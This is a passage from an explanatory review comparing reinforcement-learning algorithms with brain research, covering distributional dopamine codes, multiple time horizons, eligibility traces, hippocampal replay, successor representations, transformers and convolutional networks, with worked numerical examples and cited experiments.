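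Neurons seem unlikely to store histograms. But later in 2017 some of the same researchers described a version that needs only a small change to TD learning. It uses many units, each with its own prediction V and two learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad ones:

V ← V + α⁺δ when the error δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ when δ is negative

Take the gamble between 0 and 10. When the reward is 10, the prediction rises by α⁺(10 − V). When the reward is 0, it falls by α⁻V. The two outcomes are equally common, so the prediction stops drifting when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, which gives

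V = 10 · α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

A unit that learns four times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones has a ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) of 0.2, so it settles at 2. A unit with the opposite bias has a ratio of 0.8 and settles at 8. Equal rates give 5, the ordinary average. The same units settle elsewhere if the rewards change:

| Ratio α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) | Reward always 5 | 0 or 10, equal chance | 10 one time in ten, otherwise 0 |
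|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 3.1 |

A certain reward brings every unit to the same prediction, while a gamble spreads them out, so the set of predictions describes the risk as well as the average. Statisticians call these settling points expectiles. (The 2017 version used only the sign of each error and ignored its size, which gives quantiles, such as the median, instead.)

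Under this scheme, the same reward can produce positive errors in some units and negative errors in others. If a reward of 5 arrives after the gambling cue, the unit that settled at 2 has an error of +3, and the unit that settled at 8 has an error of −3. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same drop of juice should make some of them fire a burst and others go quiet.

### Reversal points in dopamine neurons

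Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for such a code in recordings from mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Each neuron has a reversal point, the amount at which its response changes from a dip in firing to a burst. In the standard theory, all the neurons should have the same reversal point, equal to the average reward. The 40 neurons recorded in this task had very different ones, some between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it.

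Noisy recordings could also make identical neurons look different, so the team estimated each neuron's reversal point twice, using separate halves of the trials. The two estimates were clearly correlated (0.58). Differences between animals don't explain the spread either, because in the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 fired above baseline at 5 microlitres and 5 of 16 below it.

In another task, three odors signaled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odor as if it were better than the average neuron's response implied, and 9 as if it were worse. Chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total.

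To support the theory, the variation among neurons also has to follow a particular pattern. Neurons that react more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points, just as the unit with a ratio of 0.8 settles higher than the unit with a ratio of 0.2. The recorded neurons fit this prediction. The team then treated each neuron's reversal point and slopes as an expectile and calculated the distribution of rewards that would produce the whole set. The result reproduced several of the peaks in the real distribution, which the same calculation couldn't do with simulated neurons that followed ordinary TD learning.

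The decoding is impressive for 40 cells, but it assumes that the neurons encode expectiles. Another limitation is that the theory concerns how far a prediction moves after good and bad surprises, whereas the slopes the team measured show how strongly neurons fire. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, a later study of monkeys, found the same link between predictions and slopes in neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast their responses changed after good and bad surprises, which is closer to what the theory describes, but they were cortical cells rather than dopamine neurons.

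Naoshige Uchida's laboratory had published the mouse recordings in 2015, two years before the Atari program. Neir Eshel and colleagues, in the same laboratory, used the seven-amount task for a 2016 paper, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. Researchers therefore already had the data, but they drew nearly the opposite lesson from them until an AI technique gave them a reason to look at the differences between cells. The theory was tested on old data and did not predict new data, but nobody could have tuned the experiment to suit it.

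The general idea wasn't new either. Bellemare and colleagues trace work on distributions of returns back to 1973. In neuroscience, *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (Mikhael and Bogacz, 2016) had already modelled how the brain might learn a reward's variability. The basal ganglia are a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* explains that, in this line of work, two opposed pathways through the striatum could together learn the mean and spread of a reward. AI research added a way to learn the entire distribution and evidence that doing so was useful.

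### Opposed cells in the striatum

If dopamine neurons teach a distribution of rewards, the cells that learn from them should represent that distribution. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues looked for this in the striatum in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024, published in Nature in 2025). They taught mice that some odors led to no water, some to 4 microlitres, and some to either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The fixed and variable rewards had the same average, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Two odors signaled each of the three conditions, so the researchers could separate a response to risk from a response to a particular smell.

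The researchers recorded almost 14,000 neurons in 12 mice. Activity across the population distinguished the gambles from the safe odors, and a decoder trained to tell one safe odor from one gamble also worked on the other pair. The main pattern of activity, which tracked average reward, accounted for 73% of the differences between odors, but the pattern that separated safe from risky accounted for only 10%. Single neurons devoted to risk were rarer than expected from smell responses alone, so the information about risk appears only in the neurons' combined activity.

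Lowet and colleagues then destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, the striatum still distinguished rewarded odors from unrewarded ones, but it distinguished safe from risky odors less well. The second result supports the idea that learning the spread of possible rewards depends on dopamine. The first is harder to explain under the standard account, in which learning the average reward also depends on dopamine. However, some dopamine neurons survived, and the intact side may have compensated for the loss.

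The striatum contains two main types of output cell, which carry different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. A rise in dopamine strengthens recently active connections onto D1 cells, while a fall strengthens those onto D2 cells. D1 cells therefore learn mostly from good surprises and D2 cells mostly from bad ones, which is the asymmetry that the algorithm requires. In the team's model, D1 cells come to represent the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 cells the lower end, with D2 activity rising as the prediction falls. Separate imaging of the two cell types matched the model. When the researchers used light to excite or silence each type, the model also fitted the resulting changes in licking better than several alternatives did. A version based on quantiles fitted about as well as the one based on expectiles, so the experiment can't show which statistic the cells represent.

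### Other reasons for neurons to differ

Dopamine neurons could have different reversal points without being part of a distributional learner. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma argued in 2024 that a good sensory code would have this variety, because a population of neurons transmits reward sizes most precisely if its reversal points are spread over the rewards that occur. Their model also predicts that reversal points and response slopes are related, and it fits recordings from mice and monkeys. Because it needs no separate prediction for each neuron, it is the most serious competitor to distributional learning as an explanation of the dopamine data. It was not built to explain why some striatal cells represent the upper end of the reward distribution and others the lower end.

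Other proposals concern the content of the signal. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that information about reward and about the animal's behaviour was spread unevenly across populations of dopamine neurons. *Reward Bases* proposes that different neurons track different kinds of reward, such as food and water, so that an animal that becomes thirsty can immediately reweight what it has learned. The paper's analysis found some neurons that favoured one type of reward. Neurons probably do specialise in this way, but that doesn't explain the reversal points, because the mice in those experiments only got water.

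The opposition between D1 and D2 cells also has a rival explanation. In the model from *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023), one pathway emphasises an action's past successes and the other its failures, and dopamine amplifies whichever pathway is more useful in the current environment. In this model, the opposition serves to improve choices between actions, and describing a distribution is incidental.

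The distributional scheme also requires precise wiring. Each dopamine neuron's error has to train the specific striatal cells whose prediction that neuron uses, or the predictions will converge, but dopamine neurons' widely branching axons make this targeting difficult. Rewards several steps away add another difficulty, because the standard calculation compares a unit's prediction with a sample from all the units' predictions about the next state. *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) presents a version in which each unit needs only its own prediction about that state.

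A more decisive experiment, which Dabney and colleagues suggested, would be to activate only the dopamine neurons with high reversal points and see whether the animal's learned distribution shifts upward. Without that experiment, the claim that the brain represents the spread of rewards and not just the average is partly confirmed, and the lesion and light experiments are its best support. Whether the brain learns this spread through TD errors with different biases remains contested, because a code without differently biased learners accounts for much of the dopamine evidence.

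### Several time horizons at once

The discount factor γ sets how quickly a reward's value to a TD learner falls with delay. Most programs use a single γ, which combines a reward's size and delay into one number. With γ = 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second (1 × 0.5) and a reward of 4 after three seconds (4 × 0.125) both have a value of 0.5.

A second unit with γ = 0.9 values those rewards at 0.9 and 2.92, which is 1.8 times the first unit's value for the early reward and 5.8 times for the late one. This ratio depends only on the delay, because the size of the reward cancels out. With enough different discount factors, a learner can recover the whole schedule of expected rewards, even when several are on the way. The set of values is a Laplace transform of that schedule, which the learner can invert.

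Many time horizons would also help explain hyperbolic discounting, in which people and animals discount steeply at first and then more gently. A single γ reduces the value by the same percentage for each extra second of delay. Averaging units with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 gives something similar to the hyperbolic pattern. The first second of delay reduces the value by 30%, and the eleventh reduces the remaining value by about 10%.

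The neuroscientists Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already built a model of this kind for animals in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), in which many small learners with separate discount factors together produced hyperbolic discounting. In AI, Sutton and colleagues described a robot system in 2011 that learned thousands of predictions over different horizons in parallel, and in 2019 William Fedus and colleagues found that learning many horizons at once improved a program's play on Atari games. The idea did not come from one field alone, and people moved between the two. Zeb Kurth-Nelson, for example, later worked at DeepMind and shared first authorship of the paper on reversal points.

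Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether individual dopamine neurons have their own discount factors. Mice smelled one of four odors, which signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. On average, dopamine neurons responded less to odors that signalled a longer wait. But among the 50 neurons analysed, some responded strongly only to the odor for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The constant-percentage rule fit single neurons better than the hyperbolic one, as expected if the hyperbolic pattern comes from combining neurons.

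By inverting the transform, the team could use the neurons' brief responses to the odor to estimate when the water would come, without having to train a decoder. These estimates were more accurate than those of a model with one shared discount factor at the three longer delays, but not at the shortest.

They also recorded dopamine neurons while mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. The average response ramped up, but individually 53 of the 90 neurons ramped up and 32 ramped down. Differences in discount factor between neurons would explain this. In the earlier example of ramps, the three places are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so a neuron with γ = 0.9 has no error. With γ = 0.95 the error rises from 0.045 to 0.05, and with γ = 0.8 it falls from −0.09 to −0.10.

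The best evidence comes from 43 neurons that the team recorded in both tasks. They estimated each neuron's discount factor once from its responses to odors and once from the shape of its ramps, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.45. If the differences between neurons came only from fitting noise, the estimates should have been unrelated. Paul Masset told Harvard's molecular biology department that researchers had previously taken this variability for noise. However, the discount factors did not correlate with how the mice licked while they waited, so the study doesn't show that the animals use the information.

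### A map of when and how much

A second group, in Lisbon, published a related study alongside that one. Margarida Sousa recalls in the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) that the project began with a talk about distributional learning by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, so this is a clear case of neuroscientists looking for something because AI researchers had used it. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same dopamine neurons differ in both their reversal points and their discount factors.

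Neurons differ in both their sensitivity to reward size and their time horizon, and together these differences make it possible to decode a two-dimensional map of how likely each reward size is at each future time. *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) reports that 450 milliseconds of activity after an odor is enough to do this. On trials when the mice started licking earlier, the decoded time of the reward was also earlier. The Harvard study didn't find such a link to behaviour, though this one is still a correlation.

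The researchers also changed the range of delays partway through a session. When they removed the shortest or longest delay, the neurons' discount factors shifted but stayed in the same relative order. This fits with the Harvard finding that a cell's discount factor carries over between tasks, if mostly its rank carries over. The shift also somewhat supports the sensory-code explanation, which predicts that neurons will adjust to the available rewards.

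The study used data from 43 dopamine neurons in six mice, and 29 of them came from two animals, according to the paper's supplement. A population map needs many cells, and the researchers had to assemble theirs from different sessions and animals.

*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* offers another possible explanation for the different time courses, which is that stored values fade at different speeds in different parts of the striatum. This would make dopamine signals differ by region even if all the neurons used the same discount factor. Masset and colleagues found no relation between a neuron's discount factor and its position from side to side, but they sampled only a narrow strip.

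Two laboratories have now found that discount factors vary reliably across dopamine neurons, which partly confirms the claim that these neurons predict over several time horizons. The claim still needs to be tested by intervention. For example, silencing the neurons with the shortest horizons should make a mouse more patient.

### Eligibility traces

TD learning passes credit back one step at a time. In the example of the monkey, the light and the juice, the light gained nothing on the first trial, because the pause after it had no value yet. An eligibility trace removes this delay. Every state carries a tag, e, that goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and then fades by a factor of γλ at each step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. An error changes each state in proportion to what is left of its tag:

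V ← V + αδe

With λ = 0.5 and the earlier settings, the pause has a tag of 1 and the light has a tag of 0.5 when the juice arrives on trial 1. The pause's value rises to 0.5, as before, and the light's value rises to 0.25, which it otherwise reached only after trial 2.

The brain may need such a tag to mark which synapses contributed to a reward. A neuron's pulse lasts about a millisecond, but the reward may come seconds later, and the dopamine then reaches a huge number of synapses, most of which had nothing to do with the reward. With the tag, a synapse changes only if the sending cell was active, the receiving cell was active, and a reward signal arrived before the tag ran out. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor learning rule because it adds the reward signal to the two factors in Hebb's rule.

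Harry Klopf, who worked for the US Air Force, proposed the idea of eligibility in 1972. He pictured each neuron as a pleasure seeker. In his theory, when a neuron fired, the synapses that had helped trigger it became eligible for change for a few seconds, and they grew stronger if excitation followed. Sutton and Barto adopted eligibility in their 1981 model of conditioning, and in 1983, with Charles Anderson, they used it to train a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. No one observed an eligibility trace in a synapse that responds to dopamine until decades later.

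Klopf was theorising about real neurons, and the idea that a stimulus leaves a fading trace goes back to Pavlov, so the eligibility trace hardly counts as an engineering invention later found in the brain. Klopf was also wrong about the reward signal, at least in the striatum, where it comes from dopamine rather than further excitation of the same cell. The case is valuable because theorists worked out what a synapse would need to learn from delayed rewards before anyone could check.

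In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested how the timing of dopamine affects spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory inputs. Spines grow when a synapse strengthens. In slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, the team used a laser to release the transmitter glutamate onto a single spine while making the neuron fire. They also used light to trigger dopamine release, at times ranging from before this stimulation to several seconds after it. The spine grew substantially only if dopamine arrived 0.3 to 2 seconds after the stimulation.

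They also found what sets the limit. Activity at the synapse lets dopamine switch on protein kinase A, an enzyme needed for growth, but other enzymes in the cell's thin branches quickly shut this process down. The trace therefore has a known chemical basis, unlike most of the techniques in this field. Its shape differs slightly from the programmers' version, which is strongest at the start and fades smoothly.

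Tomomi Shindou and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2019 by measuring electrical responses instead of spine growth. Dopamine strengthened synapses when it arrived two seconds after they had been active, but not at the earlier or later times tested. In the visual cortex, Kaiwen He and colleagues had found in 2015 that synapses carry separate traces for strengthening and weakening, which noradrenaline and serotonin convert into lasting changes. Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues reviewed this work in 2018 and identified four key experiments in the striatum, cortex and hippocampus. The timescales in those experiments differ considerably, so eligibility traces probably involve several related mechanisms.

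In D2 cells, which suppress actions, falls in dopamine strengthen recently active synapses. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* describes an apparent problem with this rule. If an action goes badly, the D2 cells that were active are the ones that failed to suppress it, so strengthening their inputs would make the same bad choice more likely next time. The paper's model avoids this if the brain sends a signal about the chosen action back to the striatum, activating both the D1 and the D2 cells for that action. The traces then form on D2 cells that can suppress it in future. Learning therefore depends on which cells are active when a trace forms, as well as on the trace itself.

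Evidence from whole animals and people is less direct. Marco Lehmann and colleagues showed in 2019 that people who reach a reward through a sequence of choices repeat an earlier choice more often after a single success, which one-step TD learning doesn't predict. In rats, Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues found in 2005 that dopamine responses appeared at the cue without first appearing at the moments between cue and reward, as expected if long traces assign credit directly to earlier events. But Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that in mice the response moved gradually from reward to cue. Both results could be right if training conditions affect how long the traces last, but they show that traces don't explain all of the learning.

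An eligibility trace also doesn't favor TD learning over its main rival, the theory that rewards make an animal look back for their causes, because that theory requires some record of recent events just as much.

Experiments have confirmed that the tag is a physical mechanism in the striatum. Separate laboratories have produced it, changing the timing of dopamine abolishes its effect, and a simple Hebbian rule can't explain why dopamine two seconds later makes a difference. Its role in learning is only partly confirmed, because these experiments used brain slices. A two-second window alone can't bridge a ten-second delay, so an animal that learns over longer delays must either chain predictions together, as TD learning does, or keep the record somewhere else.

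## Experience replay and predictive maps in the hippocampus

An eligibility trace in a synapse fades within seconds, but a learner can also store what happened and review it later. AI programs have done this since about 1990. The most likely place for such a store in the brain is the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people and animals need to form new memories of events. Researchers have since linked two other AI ideas, the successor representation and the transformer, to the hippocampus, though on weaker evidence.

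### Learning again from old experience

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained simulated creatures to find food while dodging enemies. Ordinary temporal-difference learners used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others are hard to obtain. Lin's programs stored the state, action, next state and reward for each step. They kept their last 100 runs and repeatedly fed them back to the learning algorithm as if they were happening again. Lin called this experience replay.

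Lin added that replay spreads credit faster when it runs backwards. Suppose a track has three places, A, B and C, with a reward of 1 after C. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. One forward replay raises only C, to 0.5, because it updates A and B before C has any value to pass back. One backward replay raises C to 0.5, then B to 0.25, then A to 0.125. With forward replay, A first gains value on the third pass.

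A program can also learn from simulated experience. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, a design that learns a model of what each action leads to and alternates between acting in the world and practising on the model. Lin compared replay with this approach and found that replay worked better, because a good model took time to learn. Lin also pointed out that a store of past experiences is itself a kind of model.

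### Replay in rats

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in each of three rats while the rats slept, looked for food, and slept again. Pairs of cells that responded to overlapping places fired together more in the later sleep than in the earlier one. Pairs that responded to separate places showed no increase, so the change reflected what the rat had just done. The increase faded with a time constant of roughly 12 minutes and was largest during ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronized activity.

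That experiment showed which cells fired together but not whether they fired in order. William Skaggs and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1996 that cells in sleeping rats preserved some of the order in which they had fired while the rats were awake. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson found that when rats paused at the end of a track, the place cells that had fired during the run fired again in reverse order. Foster and Wilson suggested that this could help the animal evaluate a sequence of events, as in reinforcement learning. Lin had recommended replaying experiences in reverse order 14 years earlier, for purely computational reasons.

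Replay also seems to matter for learning. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues electrically disrupted ripples while rats rested after training, and the rats learned a maze more slowly than controls that received the same stimulation outside ripples. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues found in 2012 that disrupting ripples in awake rats impaired their performance on a task that required them to remember where they had just been. Both methods interrupt everything that happens in a ripple, so they can't show that the impairments came from disrupting the order of firing or an update to stored values.

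### Did either side borrow?

Lin's paper cites no research on the hippocampus. Wilson and McNaughton interpreted their result as memory consolidation, in which the hippocampus plays recent events back to the neocortex for long-term storage, and they drew on theories going back to David Marr's work in 1971. Their explanation did not involve reinforcement learning. The two fields therefore seem to have developed the idea of replay independently, although AI was not first. The neuroscientists' theory was older than Lin's algorithm, and Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had already reported in 1989 that hippocampal cells active during waking fired more in later sleep.

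DeepMind's account of where it got the idea of replay changed over time. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) credited replay to Lin and did not mention the hippocampus. Their program stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them. They gave engineering reasons for this: each experience could be used many times, random sampling broke up runs of similar frames, and mixing old and new behaviour kept training stable.

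In February 2015 the company published a fuller version in Nature that cited both Lin and theories of biological memory. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis called replay "neurobiologically inspired" and reported that performance fell severely without it. Two years later Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of the brain's memory systems had "directly inspired" replay. An essay in Asterisk now describes even the 2013 program as partly a "digital echo of hippocampal replay".

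The algorithm came from Lin. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus before co-founding DeepMind, so neuroscience may well have encouraged the team to try it, but there is no sign of this in the 2013 paper. The theory that DeepMind later credited also drew partly on AI. *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), which McNaughton co-wrote, used artificial neural networks to explain why the brain might need two memory systems. A network that learns new material too quickly overwrites the old, so it helps to have a fast store that gradually retrains a slower one. Lin's work is therefore evidence of convergence, but DeepMind's is not, because by 2015 AI and neuroscience had already influenced each other.

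Experiments have confirmed that the hippocampus reactivates recent experience during ripples, and that these ripples support learning. The more specific claim that the brain uses replay to train its predictions of reward is only partly confirmed, because no one has shown that replay updates those predictions.

### Which experiences to replay

Random sampling wastes computation on experiences the agent has nothing left to learn from. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replayed experiences with large temporal-difference (TD) errors more often and outperformed uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

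Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw asked in 2018 what the ideal priority would be. They proposed that an animal should replay whichever step would add most to its future reward, and showed that this quantity is a product:

value of a replay = gain × need

Need is how often the animal can expect to be in that state from now on, with later visits discounted. Gain is how much more reward it would collect on each visit because the replay changed its choices there:

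gain = Σ Q_new(a) · [π_new(a) − π_old(a)]

The sum runs over the available actions. Q_new(a) is the predicted return from action a after the replay, and π(a) is the probability of choosing it. For example, an animal at a fork expects a return of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and always picks the better side. If a replay raises the right to 5, the animal switches, and the gain is 5 − 2 = 3. With a need of 0.5, the replay is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the replay raises the right only to 1.5, the animal still goes left and the gain is zero, even though there was a prediction error. The Atari version instead prioritizes replays by prediction error alone.

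The rule reproduces both directions of replay. Just after a rat finds a reward, gain is highest for the last step before the reward. Once a replay has updated that step, the step before it has the highest gain, and so on, so replay runs backwards along the track. Before a rat sets off, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. The rule also predicts that a larger reward should increase reverse replay much more than forward replay, as recordings published in 2016 had shown.

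In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2024) tested where the priority signal comes from by silencing dopamine neurons in the rat midbrain. They found that on familiar tracks without silencing, reverse replay at the end where the reward had grown was about four times as frequent as when both ends gave equal rewards. Silencing the neurons didn't abolish this increase. On new tracks, silencing caused extra ripples where the reward hadn't changed, but on familiar tracks, ripples still followed the reward prediction error. The brain must therefore have another source for that error besides the dopamine neurons associated with TD learning.

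Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, trained rats on a maze designed to separate rewards from prediction errors. A model with replay biased towards large prediction errors predicted the rats' behaviour better than models with no replay, random replay or replay biased towards reward. Recordings from the hippocampus and striatum also suggested that replay was biased towards prediction errors. These results support prioritised replay in general, but none of the models tested prioritised replay by gain × need.

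*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) explicitly drew its hypothesis from AI and found that brain activity suggesting replay during rest predicted how well people later revised their plans. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (2023), Wimmer, Liu and colleagues found that replay before a choice increased when planning was more useful, which fits a role for replay in planning. After the outcome, however, people replayed the paths they had visited less often recently, which looks more like protecting old memories than preparing for the next choice.

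Some results from rats are harder to reconcile with the rule. Alyssa Carey and colleagues let hungry or thirsty rats choose between an arm with food and an arm with water, and reported in 2019 that replay favoured the arm the rats were *not* choosing, where need should be low. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, found that sleeping rats replayed a track more if they had run more laps on it and less if they already knew it well. Need might explain the effect of laps, and gain might explain the effect of familiarity, but the number of replays while the rats were awake predicted both.

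*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) goes further, reproducing many of the known patterns with a model of memory retrieval that isn't designed to improve behaviour. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), which Mattar co-wrote, keeps the link to decisions but explains it differently. It treats forward replay as a mental run-through that directly guides the next choice, and its model produced replays resembling those in rat recordings.

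*Exploring replay* (2025) extends the rule by adding the value of reducing uncertainty, which gives an animal a reason to replay options it rarely takes. But an animal can't easily know how much a replay will change its choices before carrying it out. Mattar and Daw described what ideal replay would achieve, but not how neurons would select it. The product in their rule is a mathematical result, and researchers disagree about whether the hippocampus follows it.

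### The successor representation

Need has a longer history in AI. In 1993 Peter Dayan, soon to help connect TD learning with dopamine, proposed that a learner should store how often each state will follow each other state, separately from how rewarding the states are. If T is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and γ is the discount factor, the successor representation is

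M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …

I is the identity matrix, which counts the present state as one visit. The next term counts visits one step ahead, discounted once, and so on. Suppose A always leads to B, B always leads to C, and the run ends at C. With γ = 0.5, M is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

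Multiplying each entry in a state's row by the matching reward and adding the results gives that state's value. A reward of 8 at C makes A, B and C worth 2, 4 and 8. If the reward moves to B, the values become 4, 8 and 0, and the learner can compute them without running the track again. But if a new door leads straight from A to C, A's row is wrong and has to be relearned. Each row is also exactly what Mattar and Daw call need, for a learner starting in that row's state.

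Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman argued in 2017 that place cells encode this table. In their account, the cell for C fires in proportion to the last column, so it fires weakly at A, more at B and most at C. This would explain why place fields on a track stretch against the direction of travel as a rat gains experience. It would also explain why fields bend around walls, since places on opposite sides of a wall can be many steps apart. The theory also offers an explanation of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. The three researchers used only existing recordings.

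The backward stretch of place fields is weaker support for predictive maps than it looks, because Hebbian learning can also explain it. Kenneth Blum and Larry Abbott predicted the stretch in 1996 from a simple rule in which cells that fire in sequence strengthen their connections, so that the earlier cells start to trigger the later ones too soon. The two explanations may overlap, because later models show that such rules can learn something close to the successor matrix M.

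Éléonore Duvelle and colleagues tested the theory more directly in 2021. Rats moved between four boxes through doors that experimenters could lock in one or both directions. Locking a door changes which places follow which, so it should change M. The rats' behaviour showed they knew which doors were open, but their place cells did not respond to the change. Perhaps another brain area holds the table, or the cells needed more time, but the experiment did test the cells that the theory describes.

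Evidence from behaviour partly confirms the successor representation, though the claim about place cells is contested. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adjust more easily to changed rewards than to changed routes, as the successor representation predicts. People still adjusted somewhat to changed routes, so they must also have used another method, such as planning or replay. In 2022 William de Cothi and colleagues found that the paths of rats and humans in a maze with movable barriers resembled those of a successor-representation learner more than those of the main alternative models.

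### Transformers and a model of the hippocampus

In 2022 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens showed that a transformer, with some changes, is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. The model, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, moves around an environment and predicts what it will see next. It stores each sight together with a code for its location, and uses the current location code to look sights up again. A transformer's attention also looks things up by similarity:

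output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where the weights w are softmax(q · kᵢ)

Here q is the current query, kᵢ is the label on item i, and vᵢ is its content. The softmax function turns the similarities between the query and the labels into weights that add to 1. Given a cue, a Hebbian memory similarly returns a sum of its stored patterns, each weighted by its similarity to the cue. If location codes serve as the queries and labels, and sights as the contents, the two calculations are the same except for the softmax.

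The match also requires a change to the transformer. Language models usually get each word's position from a fixed formula, but this version learned its position codes and updated them with each movement. After training, some of its units resembled grid cells and place cells.

The equivalence is between two mathematical models, one of which researchers had designed to resemble the hippocampus. Animal recordings have established that place cells and grid cells exist, but nobody has measured hippocampal neurons comparing a query with stored labels or computing a softmax, so the claim that the hippocampus computes attention remains untested. The match in representation is contested, because quite different models also produce place cells and grid cells.

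## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Convolutional networks took their basic design from the visual cortex, so finding that design in the brain isn't evidence of convergence. But engineers copied only the wiring plan. Training determines what each unit responds to, and nobody adjusted those responses to match a neuron's. Any resemblance between the learned features and the brain's is therefore an empirical finding, and neuroscientists have spent more than ten years testing how close it is.

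### Convolution, pooling and shared weights

In the simplest kind of network, every unit in the first layer receives input from every pixel. A convolutional layer instead gives each unit a small patch of the image, and units at different positions all use the same short list of weights, called a filter. For a single row of pixels x and a filter with two weights, the output at position i is

z(i) = w₁x(i) + w₂x(i+1)

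The weights don't depend on i, so the layer detects the same feature at every position. The filter (−1, +1), for example, responds where brightness increases from left to right. If the pixels are 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, the outputs are 0 0 1 0 0 0, with the 1 marking the edge.

Pooling then summarises neighbouring outputs, often by keeping only the largest. Pooling the six outputs 0 0 1 0 0 0 in groups of three gives 1 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the filter's outputs become 0 1 0 0 0 0, but the pooled result is still 1 0. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, units respond to complicated shapes over large parts of the image and keep responding when those shapes shift position.

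Using the same filter everywhere, known as weight sharing, also greatly reduces the number of weights. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights. If each position in a 224 × 224-pixel grey image had its own filter, the layer would need 451,584 weights, and what the layer learned about edges in one corner wouldn't help it detect them in another.

### From the cat's visual cortex to the neocognitron

Visual signals reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the brain. Many then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This route is called the ventral stream, and it supports object recognition. V1 neurons respond to edges in a small part of the visual field. IT neurons respond to much larger areas, and some respond to whole faces or objects in many positions and sizes.

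*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces convolutional networks back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found two main types of cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar at a particular angle in one place, while complex cells respond to a bar at a particular angle in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells, which is close to how a convolutional network filters an image and then pools the results.

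Fukushima built a working network based on this idea at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK and described it in *Neocognitron* (1980). Layers of "S-cells", named after simple cells, alternated with layers of "C-cells", named after complex ones. Fukushima knew that some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station before the cortex, which was a problem for the original theory. He still used the hierarchy to describe the main flow of information, and assumed that the same arrangement continued in higher areas, where much less was known.

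The neocognitron learned from unlabelled patterns. In 1989 engineers trained a small convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits, and in 2012 a larger one, AlexNet, easily won a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Lindsay notes that resemblance to biology has not been a major influence on later designs.

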